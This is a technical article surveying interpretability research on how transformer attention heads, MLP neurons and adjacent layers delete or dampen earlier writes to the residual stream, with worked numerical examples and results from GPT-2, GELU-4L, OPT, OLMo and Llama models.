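If v is an eigenvector of a head's OV matrix with eigenvalue −0.8, the head multiplies any v it reads by −0.8. Suppose the stream at one position contains 3v, and the head at that position places 90% of its attention on the same position and 10% on positions that contain no v. Ignoring normalisation, the head writes 0.9 × (−0.8) × 3v = −2.16v, so 0.84v remains. The head would delete v completely only if the attention weight times the eigenvalue equalled −1. Because the head reads a normalised copy of the stream, no fixed eigenvalue does this on every text.

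The head has to attend to the current position because other positions usually hold different values. If it attends to an earlier position, it subtracts what it reads there from the current position's stream, whether or not that stream contains it. The head in GPT-2 Small that McDougall and colleagues studied lowers the scores of earlier tokens in this way. The exception is a vector that is the same at every position, which the head can remove wherever it attends. Attention weights sum to one, so if every position contained 3v, the head in the example would always write −2.4v.

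Negative eigenvalues alone are weak evidence of deletion. Elhage and colleagues note that a random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Most heads therefore probably have some of each. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with two heads, one of which copies what it reads. Half of the other head's eigenvalues are positive and half are complex with negative real parts, so it partly reverses some of its input while rotating it.

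Even a head with only negative eigenvalues can add to what it reads. For example, a head whose matrix has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −2) has eigenvalues −1 and −2. If the stream is (1, 1), the head writes (3, −2). This output has a projection ratio of 0.5 on the stream, so the head increases the vector by half along its own direction. This can happen because the matrix's eigenvectors are not at right angles.

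An OV matrix also doesn't show whether any component writes v on real text, so Janiak and colleagues started from recorded activations instead of weights.

### Following one head's output through GELU-4L

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They ran it on 300 texts from its training data, each 1,024 tokens long, and measured how much of each component's output was present in the stream at every later stage. They published their results in August 2023 and revised them in 2024.

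To illustrate their measure, the projection ratio, suppose a head writes b = (2, 1), whose squared length is 5, and another head in the same layer writes (1, −1). The stream is then (3, 0), and its projection ratio on b is (3 × 2 + 0 × 1) / 5 = 1.2. The ratio is above 1 because the second head's write happens to overlap with b. If later heads add (−2, −0.5), their combined output has a ratio of (−4 − 0.5) / 5 = −0.9. The stream becomes (1, −0.5), with a ratio of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

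The ratios of separate writes add up in this way, so researchers can work out which components caused a fall. But the ratio measures only the part of a write that lies along b. In the example, the later heads' output is −0.9b plus (−0.2, 0.4), and the second part has a ratio of zero.

In GELU-4L, the output of L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0) stood out. Its median ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote it, stayed there through the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

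Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios on L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it, or about 15% per head. A researcher looking for one head with a very large negative eigenvalue could easily miss deletion spread over six heads.

The quartiles for the six heads together were 70% and 113%, so at a quarter of the positions they subtracted at least 13% more than L0H2 had written. This would reverse the write unless other components made up the difference. Janiak and colleagues believe most of the variation comes from the position in the text rather than its content.

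### Hiding the write from the later heads

A negative ratio could also arise if the six heads always wrote in this direction, whatever L0H2 did. To test this, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* uses path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves the other connections alone. The researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the value input of the layer-2 heads, which determines what those heads copy. The queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, still included L0H2's output, as did the residual stream.

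With the write hidden in this way, the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal depends on the heads reading L0H2's output. Janiak and colleagues put this share at about 85%. The rest may be a fixed part of what the heads write, or it may depend on L0H2 indirectly, since the layer 0 MLP and the layer 1 components had already read its output and could have passed on something derived from it.

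This result is stronger evidence than a negative cosine between two writes, because it shows what the later heads would have written otherwise. It also isolates attention's response to an earlier write, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan's calculation does not.

In the patched run, the ratio fell again after layer 2, so later components removed some of what the six heads had left behind. These components have much less to remove in a normal run. Disabling the six heads and measuring only the final stream would therefore underestimate how much those heads normally delete.

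### How deletion misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) counts L0H2's write as if all of it reached the end of the model. If the write points towards some token's output vector, DLA assigns L0H2 a large positive contribution to that token's score, and assigns the six later heads a negative contribution that mostly cancels it.

Janiak and colleagues tested on 30 texts whether the six heads delete L0H2's output. At each of about 30,000 positions, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the difference between their logits. They then did the same for the part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, where perfect deletion would give −1 for both.

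The slope means that for every unit of DLA attributed to L0H2, the later heads cancelled about 0.61. This is less than the 90.7% they removed along L0H2's direction, partly because the calculation leaves out the roughly 15% of the removal that did not depend directly on L0H2. The rest of the gap can arise because the two measurements use different directions. In the worked example, the later heads removed 90% of b = (2, 1) by writing (−2, −0.5). If the difference between two tokens' output vectors is (1, 0), b contributes 2 and the later heads contribute −2, so the effect cancels completely. If the difference is (0, 1), b contributes 1 and the later heads contribute −0.5, so half of the effect remains.

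Researchers could easily overlook this cancellation in ordinary DLA results. In the forum version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, the correlation was only −0.16 when calculated from the six heads' entire output. The heads probably also have other functions, which hide the relationship unless one already knows which part of their output to isolate.

The researchers also wrote four prompts to show the problem. They first looked for tokens whose output vectors aligned with L0H2's write, then found texts for which one of these tokens was the model's top prediction.

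| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class, up to the `def` that begins a method | `__` | `get` | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

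DLA attributed between 0.25 and 1.0 of these differences to L0H2. Taken at face value, this means that L0H2 made the top token 1.28 to 2.7 times more likely relative to the second. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, its DLA values stayed the same. In the same test, the DLA values of the four highest-scoring heads for each prompt changed a great deal. L0H2 therefore seems to promote "State" after "Michigan" without using the word "Michigan".

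Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 has no direct effect on these predictions. The unchanged values don't prove this, because a head that raised the score of "State" by the same amount on every text would pass the same test and still affect the prediction. The better evidence is that the later heads remove most of what L0H2 writes.

"No direct effect" is also confusing, because the direct effect is exactly what DLA estimates. The later heads' response is an indirect effect, and the total of the two is close to zero. The researchers use the terms this way in their own advice when they say that a deleted write's direct and indirect effects should cancel. DLA is therefore misleading when someone mistakes a direct effect for the head's whole contribution to the prediction.

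A more exact version of DLA would not solve this problem. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes models fine-tuned to work without normalisation. DLA gives the exact direct effect in these models because it doesn't have to treat the final normalisation as a fixed scaling, but the direct effect of a deleted write can still be large.

Later work has encountered similar cancellation. *AtP* (2024) examines a fast approximation to activation patching that sometimes misses important components. In two of the most significant misses, the component's direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times its total effect, so indirect effects must have offset most of it. The median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. These ratios do not show that a vector was deleted, since a later component can oppose its effect on the logits without removing it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring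 Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) warns that its own score, which also follows the direct path to the output, can have the wrong sign when a later head cancels an earlier head's output. Overshooting like that seen in GELU-4L could cause this, because DLA counts the original write at full size even though only a small, reversed copy of it remains.

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing DLA on prompts with different correct answers. This should expose a head like L0H2, which would appear to help when "State" is the correct answer and hurt when it isn't. They also recommend activation patching, but if a head writes the same vector on every text, patching in its output from another text changes nothing, whether or not later heads delete that vector. Zero ablation avoids this problem by replacing the head's output with zeros.

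### Whether the deletion removed information

The GELU-4L experiments establish only the first two of the five conditions for memory management. These are that the later heads oppose L0H2's write and that they do so because they read it.

The unchanged DLA values raise doubts about how much information there was to erase. If most of L0H2's write is the same on every text, later heads could remove nearly all of its length without removing any information. Suppose a head writes (2, 0.5) on some texts and (2, −0.5) on others, and later heads cancel only the constant part, (2, 0). The stream then contains (0, 0.5) or (0, −0.5). Its projection ratio on the original write is 0.25 / 4.25, or about 0.06, which suggests that 94% of the write was removed, but a later component can still distinguish the two cases perfectly.

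The evidence doesn't settle whether L0H2 is like this. Its DLA values stayed constant for four pairs of tokens, but these cover only four directions out of 512, and the rest of its write could still vary with the text. The write could also vary with position, as Janiak and colleagues suspect. The experiment couldn't rule this out because the replacement texts were the same length as the originals.

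Even if L0H2's output carries positional information, removing that output may not erase the information from the stream. GELU-4L adds a positional embedding to the stream before the first layer, and L0H2 can compute the position only from what is already there. Unless other components also remove the embedding, the later heads may delete only a second copy of the position, perhaps in a form that the early layers can use more easily.

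One could separate these possibilities by subtracting L0H2's average write over all texts and positions, then measuring the projection ratio for what remains. Subtracting the average at each position instead would isolate the part that depends on the text. A linear probe could then test whether anything L0H2 wrote is harder to recover after layer 2.

The model could use L0H2's output before later heads remove it, because the output stays in the residual stream at full strength while the MLP in layer 0 and the attention heads and MLP in layer 1 read from the stream. But Janiak and colleagues did not test whether any component in GELU-4L depends on this output. Hiding it from those early components, but not from layer 2, would show whether the model's predictions get worse.

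They did not show that the removal helps the model either. Their patched run left 91% of the write in the stream after layer 2's attention, so they had already done most of the experiment needed to test this. They reported how the projection ratios changed in that run, but not whether the model predicted the next token less accurately.

If the predictions got worse, the leftover write might be interfering with later components or directly raising the logits of "State", "Church" and similar tokens. To tell these apart, an experimenter could let the later layers read the leftover write and then subtract it just before the output matrix. If the predictions recovered, the damage came from the direct effect on the logits.

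The argument from limited room also explains little if the write is nearly constant. A constant vector occupies one direction out of 512, and a random reading direction adjusted to avoid it loses on average about 0.2% of its squared length, a small loss compared with using six heads to remove the write. Another possible explanation is that L0H2 cannot switch off. Its attention weights always sum to one, so it writes some mixture of what it reads even where the early layers don't need it, and the later heads may have learned to remove this unneeded output. No one has tested this explanation.

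### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have replicated the head-level result in a larger model as of October 2026. Janiak and colleagues suggested looking at two studies that reported high DLA values for early heads. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, and Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a four-layer model completes Python documentation. If later heads cancel what these early heads write, the early heads may matter less to the tasks than their DLA values suggest.

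The closest results from larger models concern whole layers. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly oppose each other in five of seven model families; GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. They concluded that attention and MLPs produce the effect together. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the two separately in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at several points in training. Attention's contribution along the direction of the previous layer's write never exceeded about 3% of that write's size, whether it reinforced the write or opposed it. The MLP's damping of the write grew from almost nothing to 30%.

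These averages suggest that attention as a whole accounts for little of the opposition to the previous layer's write in OLMo-1B. They do not rule out a case like L0H2, because they combine all the heads in a layer and treat that write as a single vector. A few heads that cancel one head's output from two layers earlier would barely affect the averages. To find such heads, researchers would have to repeat Janiak and colleagues' GELU-4L search in OLMo-1B and follow each head's output separately through the later layers.

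## Neurons that write against what they read

Attention accounted for so little of the opposition in OLMo-1B that MLP neurons are a more likely place to find deletion. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested that some MLP neurons delete information, because the cosine between their input and output weights was very negative. Computing this cosine for every neuron requires only the model's weights.

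### What the cosine measures

A neuron's reading r is the dot product of its input weight with the normalised stream. Neurons in many older models also have a bias b, a learned number that shifts the point at which the neuron switches on. A plain neuron writes g(r + b) w_out. If we leave normalisation out, this write changes the neuron's own reading by

change in r = g(r + b) ‖w_in‖ ‖w_out‖ cos(w_in, w_out)

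When the neuron is active, the factors multiplying the cosine are all positive, so the neuron subtracts the direction it detects if the cosine is negative and adds more of that direction if the cosine is positive.

The size of the change also depends on the lengths of the weights. Take three ReLU neurons with input weight (1, 0) and no bias, each reading 3 on the first axis:

| Output weight | Cosine | Write | Left on the first axis |
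|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (−3, 0) | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −1 | (−0.3, 0) | 2.7 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | (−2.4, 1.8) | 0.6 |

The first two neurons have the same cosine, but one removes the whole value and the other a tenth of it. The third removes most of the value and also writes 1.8 along the second axis.

The cosine also doesn't show which component wrote the value that a neuron cancels. These neurons would subtract the same vector whether an attention head, an earlier neuron or the token's embedding had put the 3 there. Researchers need recorded activations to find out which component wrote it and whether the model had already used it.

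### The most active neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights with how often the neuron is active, in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M, another small model. Almost all the neurons that were active very often had input and output weights in nearly opposite directions, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers. The researchers listed this among the results they did not fully understand.

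Chance can't explain the pattern, because the cosine of two random vectors in a 768-dimensional stream has a standard deviation of about 0.036, and the cosines in these models reached about −0.8. They rarely went beyond ±0.8, so even the most opposed neurons resemble the third row of the table. At a cosine of −0.8, 36% of the output weight's squared length is perpendicular to the input weight.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that such neurons might delete information generically or only in some cases. A neuron that is almost always active fits generic deletion better, but it may not erase much. Suppose its bias b is 4 and its write lowers its reading r by half of r + b. A reading of 3 becomes −0.5 and a reading of 1 becomes −1.5. The difference between them shrinks from 2 to 1, but a later component can still distinguish them. Both readings would end at the same value, −4, only if the neuron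 subtracted all of r + b.

The position of these neurons does not fit well with the argument that models delete information because the stream has limited room. The first quarter of GPT-2 Small is only three layers, and at that point the stream holds little besides the embeddings and the output of a few layers. If space were the reason for deletion, we would expect more of it later, after many more components have written to the stream. Early neurons may instead delete something specific, and the most obvious candidate is the current token's embedding.

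### Neurons that remove the current token

The stream at each position starts as a representation of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. Later writes could obscure the current token's identity, or the model could remove it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports evidence of removal in OPT, a family of models with ReLU neurons and 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

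They first looked for neurons in the first half of each model that respond to particular tokens, using more than 5 million tokens of text. A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most detected variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

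Voita and colleagues then multiplied each detector's output weight by the output matrix to see which tokens it promoted and which it suppressed. The "school" neuron, in layer 10, promoted "girl", "boy", "House" and "district", and the tokens it suppressed most strongly were the various spellings of "school". A neuron in layer 5 that detected "weather" promoted "patterns" and "conditions" and suppressed "weather". More than 80% of the token detectors suppressed the tokens that activated them.

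A write in a random direction would oppose its trigger about half the time, so 80% is a high share. But a neuron that lowered the scores of most tokens would probably lower its trigger's score too, so it would be fairer to compare the trigger with other tokens of similar frequency. The examples are more convincing than the overall share because their triggers rank at or near the bottom of the whole vocabulary, though Voita and colleagues note that this is not true of every detector.

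Subtracting a token's embedding could serve both to clear space in the residual stream and to prevent repetition. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its embeddings and its output vectors, so the embedding of "school" directly raises the score of "school" as the next word. Subtracting that vector deletes the current token from the stream and also makes the model less likely to repeat it. Preventing repetition would be a form of suppression, and it would help even if the stream had plenty of room. One could distinguish the two purposes in a model with separate input and output matrices by checking which of the two "school" vectors the neuron opposes.

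Voita and colleagues did not ablate the detectors, so their results don't show how much of the token's embedding the detectors remove or whether the model predicts worse without them. Their method also ignores input weights. A detector might recognise "school" from something an earlier layer derived from the embedding, and then the cosine between the detector's input and output weights could be close to zero.

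One 350-million-parameter model in the family did not have the same sparse, token-specific neurons. It normalises after each attention and MLP block, whereas the others normalise before each block. This is only one model, but the difference suggests that token detectors depend on the architecture.

The same experiments weaken the case that the stream is crowded in the early layers of a large model. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated across more than 20 million tokens. Counting neurons therefore greatly overstates how much the early layers add to the stream.

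### How a gate makes deletion conditional

The gated neurons in Llama, OLMo and many other recent language models each have two input weights, a gate and a linear input, and one output weight. With z for the normalised stream:

activation = SiLU(w_gate · z) × (w_in · z)

write = activation × w_out

SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)). It is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to 0 when t is very negative.

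Suppose the linear input weight is (1, 0), the output weight is (−0.5, 0) and the gate's pre-activation is 2. SiLU(2) is 1.76, so the neuron subtracts 1.76 × 0.5, or 88%, of the value on the first axis. A value of 3 becomes 0.36, and −3 becomes −0.36. A plain ReLU neuron can remove only one of these two values, which is why the hand-built design in Yang and colleagues' cookbook needs neurons in pairs. If the gate's pre-activation is 0, the value stays the same. The gate can therefore restrict deletion to certain texts, such as those where the next word is likely to be a verb.

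A gated neuron has three weight vectors, so a single cosine can't describe it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort gated neurons into six classes by comparing the output weight with each of the two input weights. They call neurons that strengthen what they read "enrichment" neurons and those that weaken it "depletion" neurons. Only the size of the cosine between the gate and output weights matters, because flipping the signs of both the linear input weight and the output weight reverses that cosine's sign without changing the neuron's behaviour.

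| Class | Cosine of linear input and output | Cosine of gate and output, ignoring sign | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 260 (0.1%) |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12,483 (3.5%) |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 23,942 (6.8%) |
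| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 192,377 (54.6%) |

Conditional depletion fits the definition of deletion better than plain depletion does. If the gate's reading stays the same, doubling the value the linear input reads doubles what the neuron subtracts. In a plain depletion neuron, the gate reads roughly the same direction as the linear input, so the two readings rise together and the write grows faster than the value. If all three weight vectors have length 1 and lie along one axis, the neuron removes 73% of a value of 1 but 176% of a value of 2, leaving −1.52.

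"Conditional" can also be misleading, because the gate sometimes makes detection of a single concept more precise instead of adding a separate condition. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose gate and linear input are far from parallel but respond to the same concept. They call this double checking. It is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1).

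Proportional change neurons can also delete, although their linear input and output weights are nearly perpendicular. For example, a neuron's gate and output weights might both point towards "review", while its linear input detects whether the next word is likely to be a verb. If "review" is present and a verb is unlikely, the linear input is negative and the neuron subtracts "review". A search for opposed linear input and output weights would miss this neuron.

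The threshold of 0.5 also misses weaker opposition. Gerstner and Schütze describe it as fairly permissive, but in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions it is 32 standard deviations from the average cosine between random vectors. Suppose two neurons both read (1, 0) and have output weights (−0.3, 0.95) and (−0.3, −0.95). The cosine between each neuron's input and output weights is only −0.3. If the neurons have the same activation, their writes on the second axis cancel, and together they only subtract from the first. A layer could thus delete a write without any depletion neurons, much as six heads in GELU-4L shared the removal of one head's output.

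### When the gate is closed

The classes assume that the gate's reading is positive. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a gate that is nearly closed reverses the sign of the write. For a strengthening neuron whose linear input reads 2:

| Gate reading | SiLU | Activation | Effect on the direction it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 5.72 | Adds to it |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | Adds to it |
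| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.54 | Subtracts from it |
| −5 | −0.03 | −0.07 | Subtracts very little |

When the gate value is −1, a neuron classified as strengthening based on its weights subtracts what it reads, and a weakening neuron would add to it. The weights alone therefore do not determine the sign of a gated neuron's effect.

Plain neurons without a bias do not have this problem. With SiLU or the similar GELU, a negative reading gives a negative activation. An opposed output weight then raises the reading towards zero, so the neuron still weakens what it reads. The reversal happens in a gated neuron when the gate is negative and the linear input is positive.

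SiLU never falls below about −0.28, which limits the reversed write, but it has no upper limit when the gate is open. One closed gate therefore has a small effect, but a layer contains thousands of neurons, and their small writes may add up.

Gerstner and Schütze found a reversal of this kind in the last layer of OLMo-7B. The neuron's linear input weight points towards "again", while its gate and output weights point away from it. The cosine between linear input and output is −0.85, so this is clearly a depletion neuron. It behaves in three ways:

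| Gate reading | Linear input reading | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Lowers it |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Raises it, cancelling evidence against "again" |
| Slightly negative | Positive | Slightly negative | Raises it further |

The first case often occurs at punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where the neuron may keep the model from mistakenly predicting "again". The third occurs when "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". The depletion neuron then strengthens "again", even though its weights suggest that it should remove the word.

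The "again" neuron is one of six that Gerstner and Schütze examined, one per class. They picked neurons whose output weights strongly favour or oppose a particular set of tokens, because these are easier to interpret, so the six do not indicate how common such reversals are. They then looked at the texts that activated each neuron most strongly among 20 million tokens of the model's training data. They did not ablate the "again" neuron to measure its effect on the prediction.

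### Early strengthening and late weakening

Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosine between each neuron's linear input and output weights in 12 models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In every model, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. A negative median means only that more than half of a layer's neurons tend to weaken the direction they read. Few of them pass the −0.5 threshold.

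Across whole models, enrichment is much more common than depletion. In OLMo-7B, the two enrichment classes have about nine times as many neurons as the two depletion classes. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along or against a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of that quarter are conditional enrichment neurons, so both kinds of depletion, plain enrichment and proportional change together make up less than 5% of the model's neurons.

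This reverses the pattern in GPT-2, where neurons with opposed weights were mostly in early layers, and contrasts with the token detectors in OPT. In an example Gerstner and Schütze picked informally, a layer 4 neuron in OLMo-7B is active on "Egypt", and its linear input and output weights both point towards "Egypt", so it seems to reinforce the current token. They conclude that findings from older models may not apply to gated ones, but the two groups of models also differ in other ways, so the gates may not be the cause.

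In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in eight models and proposed four stages of processing. In the last stage, "residual sharpening", the model would remove features that it does not need for predicting the next token. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late depletion neurons remove these features. The evidence so far is mainly that the neurons and the proposed stage both occur late in the model, and Gerstner and Schütze left the ablation experiments to future work.

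Some details from OLMo-7B fit this explanation. Of the 243 depletion neurons whose three weights line up as expected, 124 have output weights that strongly favour or oppose particular sets of tokens. However, depletion is not the same as suppression. A rough automatic classification found 410 suppression neurons in the model, which lower the scores of related tokens, and only one of them belongs to a depletion class. Two other conditional depletion neurons, both in the last layer, write mostly along directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so their effect may be calibration.

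Late depletion neurons may sharpen predictions, but they are poor candidates for memory management because few or no later layers remain to use the space they clear. Conditional depletion neurons in the middle of a model are better candidates. They are most common in OLMo-1B, where they make up 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons in layer 9 of 16, leaving more than a third of the layers to use any space they clear. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured MLP damping in the same model, so one could ablate these 1,418 neurons and see how much of the damping in that layer disappears.

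## Adjacent layers that partly cancel each other

A neuron's weights show what it could subtract from the stream, but not how much a whole layer subtracts when a model processes text. Patrawala and colleagues measured this by comparing what each layer writes with what the next layer writes. They found that successive writes partly oppose each other in most of the models they tested, and suggested that each layer removes some of the previous layer's tentative predictions. In October 2026, Dam and Gopalakrishnan proposed instead that gated MLPs, on average, shrink whatever they read, no matter which layer wrote it.

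### How strongly successive writes oppose each other

For each token, Patrawala and colleagues computed the cosine between the total outputs of adjacent layers. Over about 100,000 tokens, they report an average cosine of about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, with some pairs of layers as low as −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

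If the writes of two adjacent layers have a cosine of −0.2 and are equally long, the second removes 20% of the first. Most of the second write does something else, since 96% of its squared length is perpendicular to the first.

The average may also be weaker than −0.2. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the released code on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they got an average of −0.123 over the sixteen pairs of layers where the effect mainly appears, and −0.212 for the strongest pair. The original histogram for Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with this, because most cosines lie near −0.2 but a smaller group near +0.1 raises the average.

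Patrawala and colleagues count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of adjacent layers, the token "202" averages 16.7 corrections and "sustainability" averages 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation tend to have the most corrections. The researchers think this is because the meaning of such tokens depends heavily on the surrounding text. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context adds about one correction.

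Models learn this opposition during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training. By 21%, or about 500 billion tokens, it had appeared between the middle layers, and it later grew stronger and spread to more of them.

To test whether a layer responds to the previous layer's write, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of that write in the layer's input. They added αa to the input, where a is the write and α ranges from −1 to 1, so the write was doubled at α = 1 and removed at α = −1. The layer's opposition to the write grew almost linearly with α. When the write was removed, the layer tended to write in the direction of the missing vector, which resembles self-repair.

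The opposition therefore depends on what the previous layer wrote, but a layer that subtracted a fifth of everything it read would respond the same way.

### The propose-and-reject explanation

To find out whether layers target particular directions, Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian of a layer's write with respect to its input. This is a matrix J such that a small change Δ in the input changes the write by approximately JΔ.

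The layer opposes Δ if the dot product Δ · JΔ is negative. This number stays the same if we replace J with its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, whose eigenvectors are all at right angles to one another. Each eigenvalue then gives the layer's response along one direction:

- At −1, the layer cancels whatever arrives along that direction.
- At 0, it leaves the direction alone.
- At 0.5, it adds half as much again.

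In two dimensions, suppose the eigenvalue is −1 on the first axis and 0.5 on the second. If the previous layer writes (3, 2), the next layer writes (−3, 1), and the two sum to (0, 3).

Patrawala and colleagues chose 50 cases in Llama 3.1 8B where successive writes opposed each other. For each case, they took the 50 eigenvectors that carried most of the previous write. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5. In another 50 cases, where the writes were roughly perpendicular, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. A layer that shrank everything by 20% would instead have all its eigenvalues at −0.2, so the researchers concluded that layers correct selectively.

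This fits their untested suggestion that one layer proposes features and the next rejects some of them, which they call "propose and reject". It would explain why tokens such as "202", whose meaning depends on what comes before, receive so many corrections. It would also explain how a layer can oppose the previous layer's write when it receives only the sum of all earlier writes. The layer would only have to detect that a feature was wrong, whichever layer wrote it.

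They also considered whether normalisation could be the cause. It removes the stream's length from each layer's input, so a layer might write too much and the next layer might then correct the excess. But the opposition also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise each component's output before adding it to the stream, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What the next layer writes because of the previous one

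A layer can write against the previous write for several reasons, and a single cosine combines them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan separate these reasons with the two quantities defined earlier. Along the previous write, the next MLP's output is the co-writing C, which it would write anyway, minus the damping D, which is how much less it writes because it reads the previous write. Adding attention's part, A, gives the whole layer's output along the previous write, as a share of that write's length:

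A + C − D

The next layer opposes the previous write when D is larger than A + C. This is true by definition, so we learn about a model only from the sizes of the three parts. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured these sizes in the layers between one-eighth and five-eighths of the way through each model. They left out the first token, the five coordinates with the largest writes, and each layer's average write, because these can dominate a cosine.

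| Model | Attention, A | Co-writing, C | Damping, D | Total, A + C − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| GPT-2 | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 |

(Some totals differ by 0.001 because of rounding.)

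In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer removes 13.5% of the previous layer's write, almost entirely through its MLP. If the MLP could not read that write, it would add another 14.8% of it, but reading it lowers this by 27.6 percentage points. GPT-2's MLPs also damp the previous write when they read it, but its layers write so much in the same direction regardless that they reinforce it overall.

OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of a layer's MLPs, does not show cancellation either. In another such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the two layers in every adjacent pair reinforce each other on average. Cancellation is common but not universal in the gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested.

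These sizes make it less puzzling that a model would remove a write after only one layer could use it. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 86% of the average write survives the next layer, so later layers can still read most of it. The sizes don't explain why the next layer removes some parts of a write almost completely.

Later layers also keep damping the write. In the ten gated models, the MLP two layers after the write still damps it 90% to 95% as strongly, relative to the write's length. But the average cosine there is close to zero, partly because the layer in between has already removed some of the write and partly because attention adds more in the write's direction. So the opposition can be concentrated in adjacent layers even if no MLP responds differently to the latest write than to older ones.

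### How closed gates add up to a contraction

In gated models, most of this damping comes from strengthening neurons whose closed gates make them subtract a little of what they read.

In a two-dimensional example without normalisation, two strengthening neurons have closed gates, and the SiLU output is −0.2 for both. One neuron reads from and writes to the first axis, and the other does the same on the second. If the stream is (3, 2), they write (−0.6, −0.4), which shrinks the stream by 20%. If the previous layer wrote (3, 0), the damping of that vector is 0.2, but so is the damping of any other vector.

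A real layer has thousands of neurons, each reading and writing its own directions. Averaged over random directions, the damping from one neuron's linear input is proportional to

−SiLU(gate reading) × (w_in · w_out)

up to the learned scale factors in the normalisation. In a strengthening neuron with a closed gate, SiLU is negative and the dot product of the weights is positive, so the damping is positive. One neuron contributes very little, but all such neurons contribute with the same sign, so their effects add up.

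In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 79% of gates are closed on average. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also split its damping of 0.276 by the type of neuron and the state of its gate:

| Neurons | Gate closed | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | 0.290 | −0.033 |
| Weakening | −0.003 | 0.021 |

Here a neuron counts as strengthening if its output weight points even slightly towards its linear input weight. This definition includes many neurons that Gerstner and Schütze's thresholds exclude from the enrichment classes.

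In all ten gated models, closed strengthening neurons account for between 71% and 140% of the damping. The share can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons have the opposite effect. Pythia-160M has no gates, and its damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights.

The contraction is uneven. On average, a middle-layer MLP shrinks a random direction by 15% to 46%, depending on the model, but 22% to 38% of directions grow instead. This unevenness matters because it changes how strong one feature is relative to another. A perfectly even contraction would delete nothing. In the example with two neurons, the stream becomes (2.4, 1.6), which points the same way as (3, 2), so the next component receives the same values after normalisation.

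### Comparing a write with another token's write

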